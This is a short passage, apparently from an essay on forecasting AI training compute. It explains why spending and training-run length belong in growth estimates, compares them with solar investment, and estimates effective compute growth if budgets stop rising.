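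The same goes for AI. Cotra wanted to know when a developer could afford a training run of a given size, which depends on spending, so spending belongs in the product. If spending and run length kept growing at their old rates, a five-year forecast that left them out would be about 130 times too low. They are also the factors most likely to change suddenly. Solar investors cut their spending by 11.5% in one year, whereas savings from cheaper manufacturing methods usually last. If AI companies stopped raising their budgets and lengthening their runs, effective compute would still grow 4x a year, provided that slower growth in research funding didn't also slow software progress.
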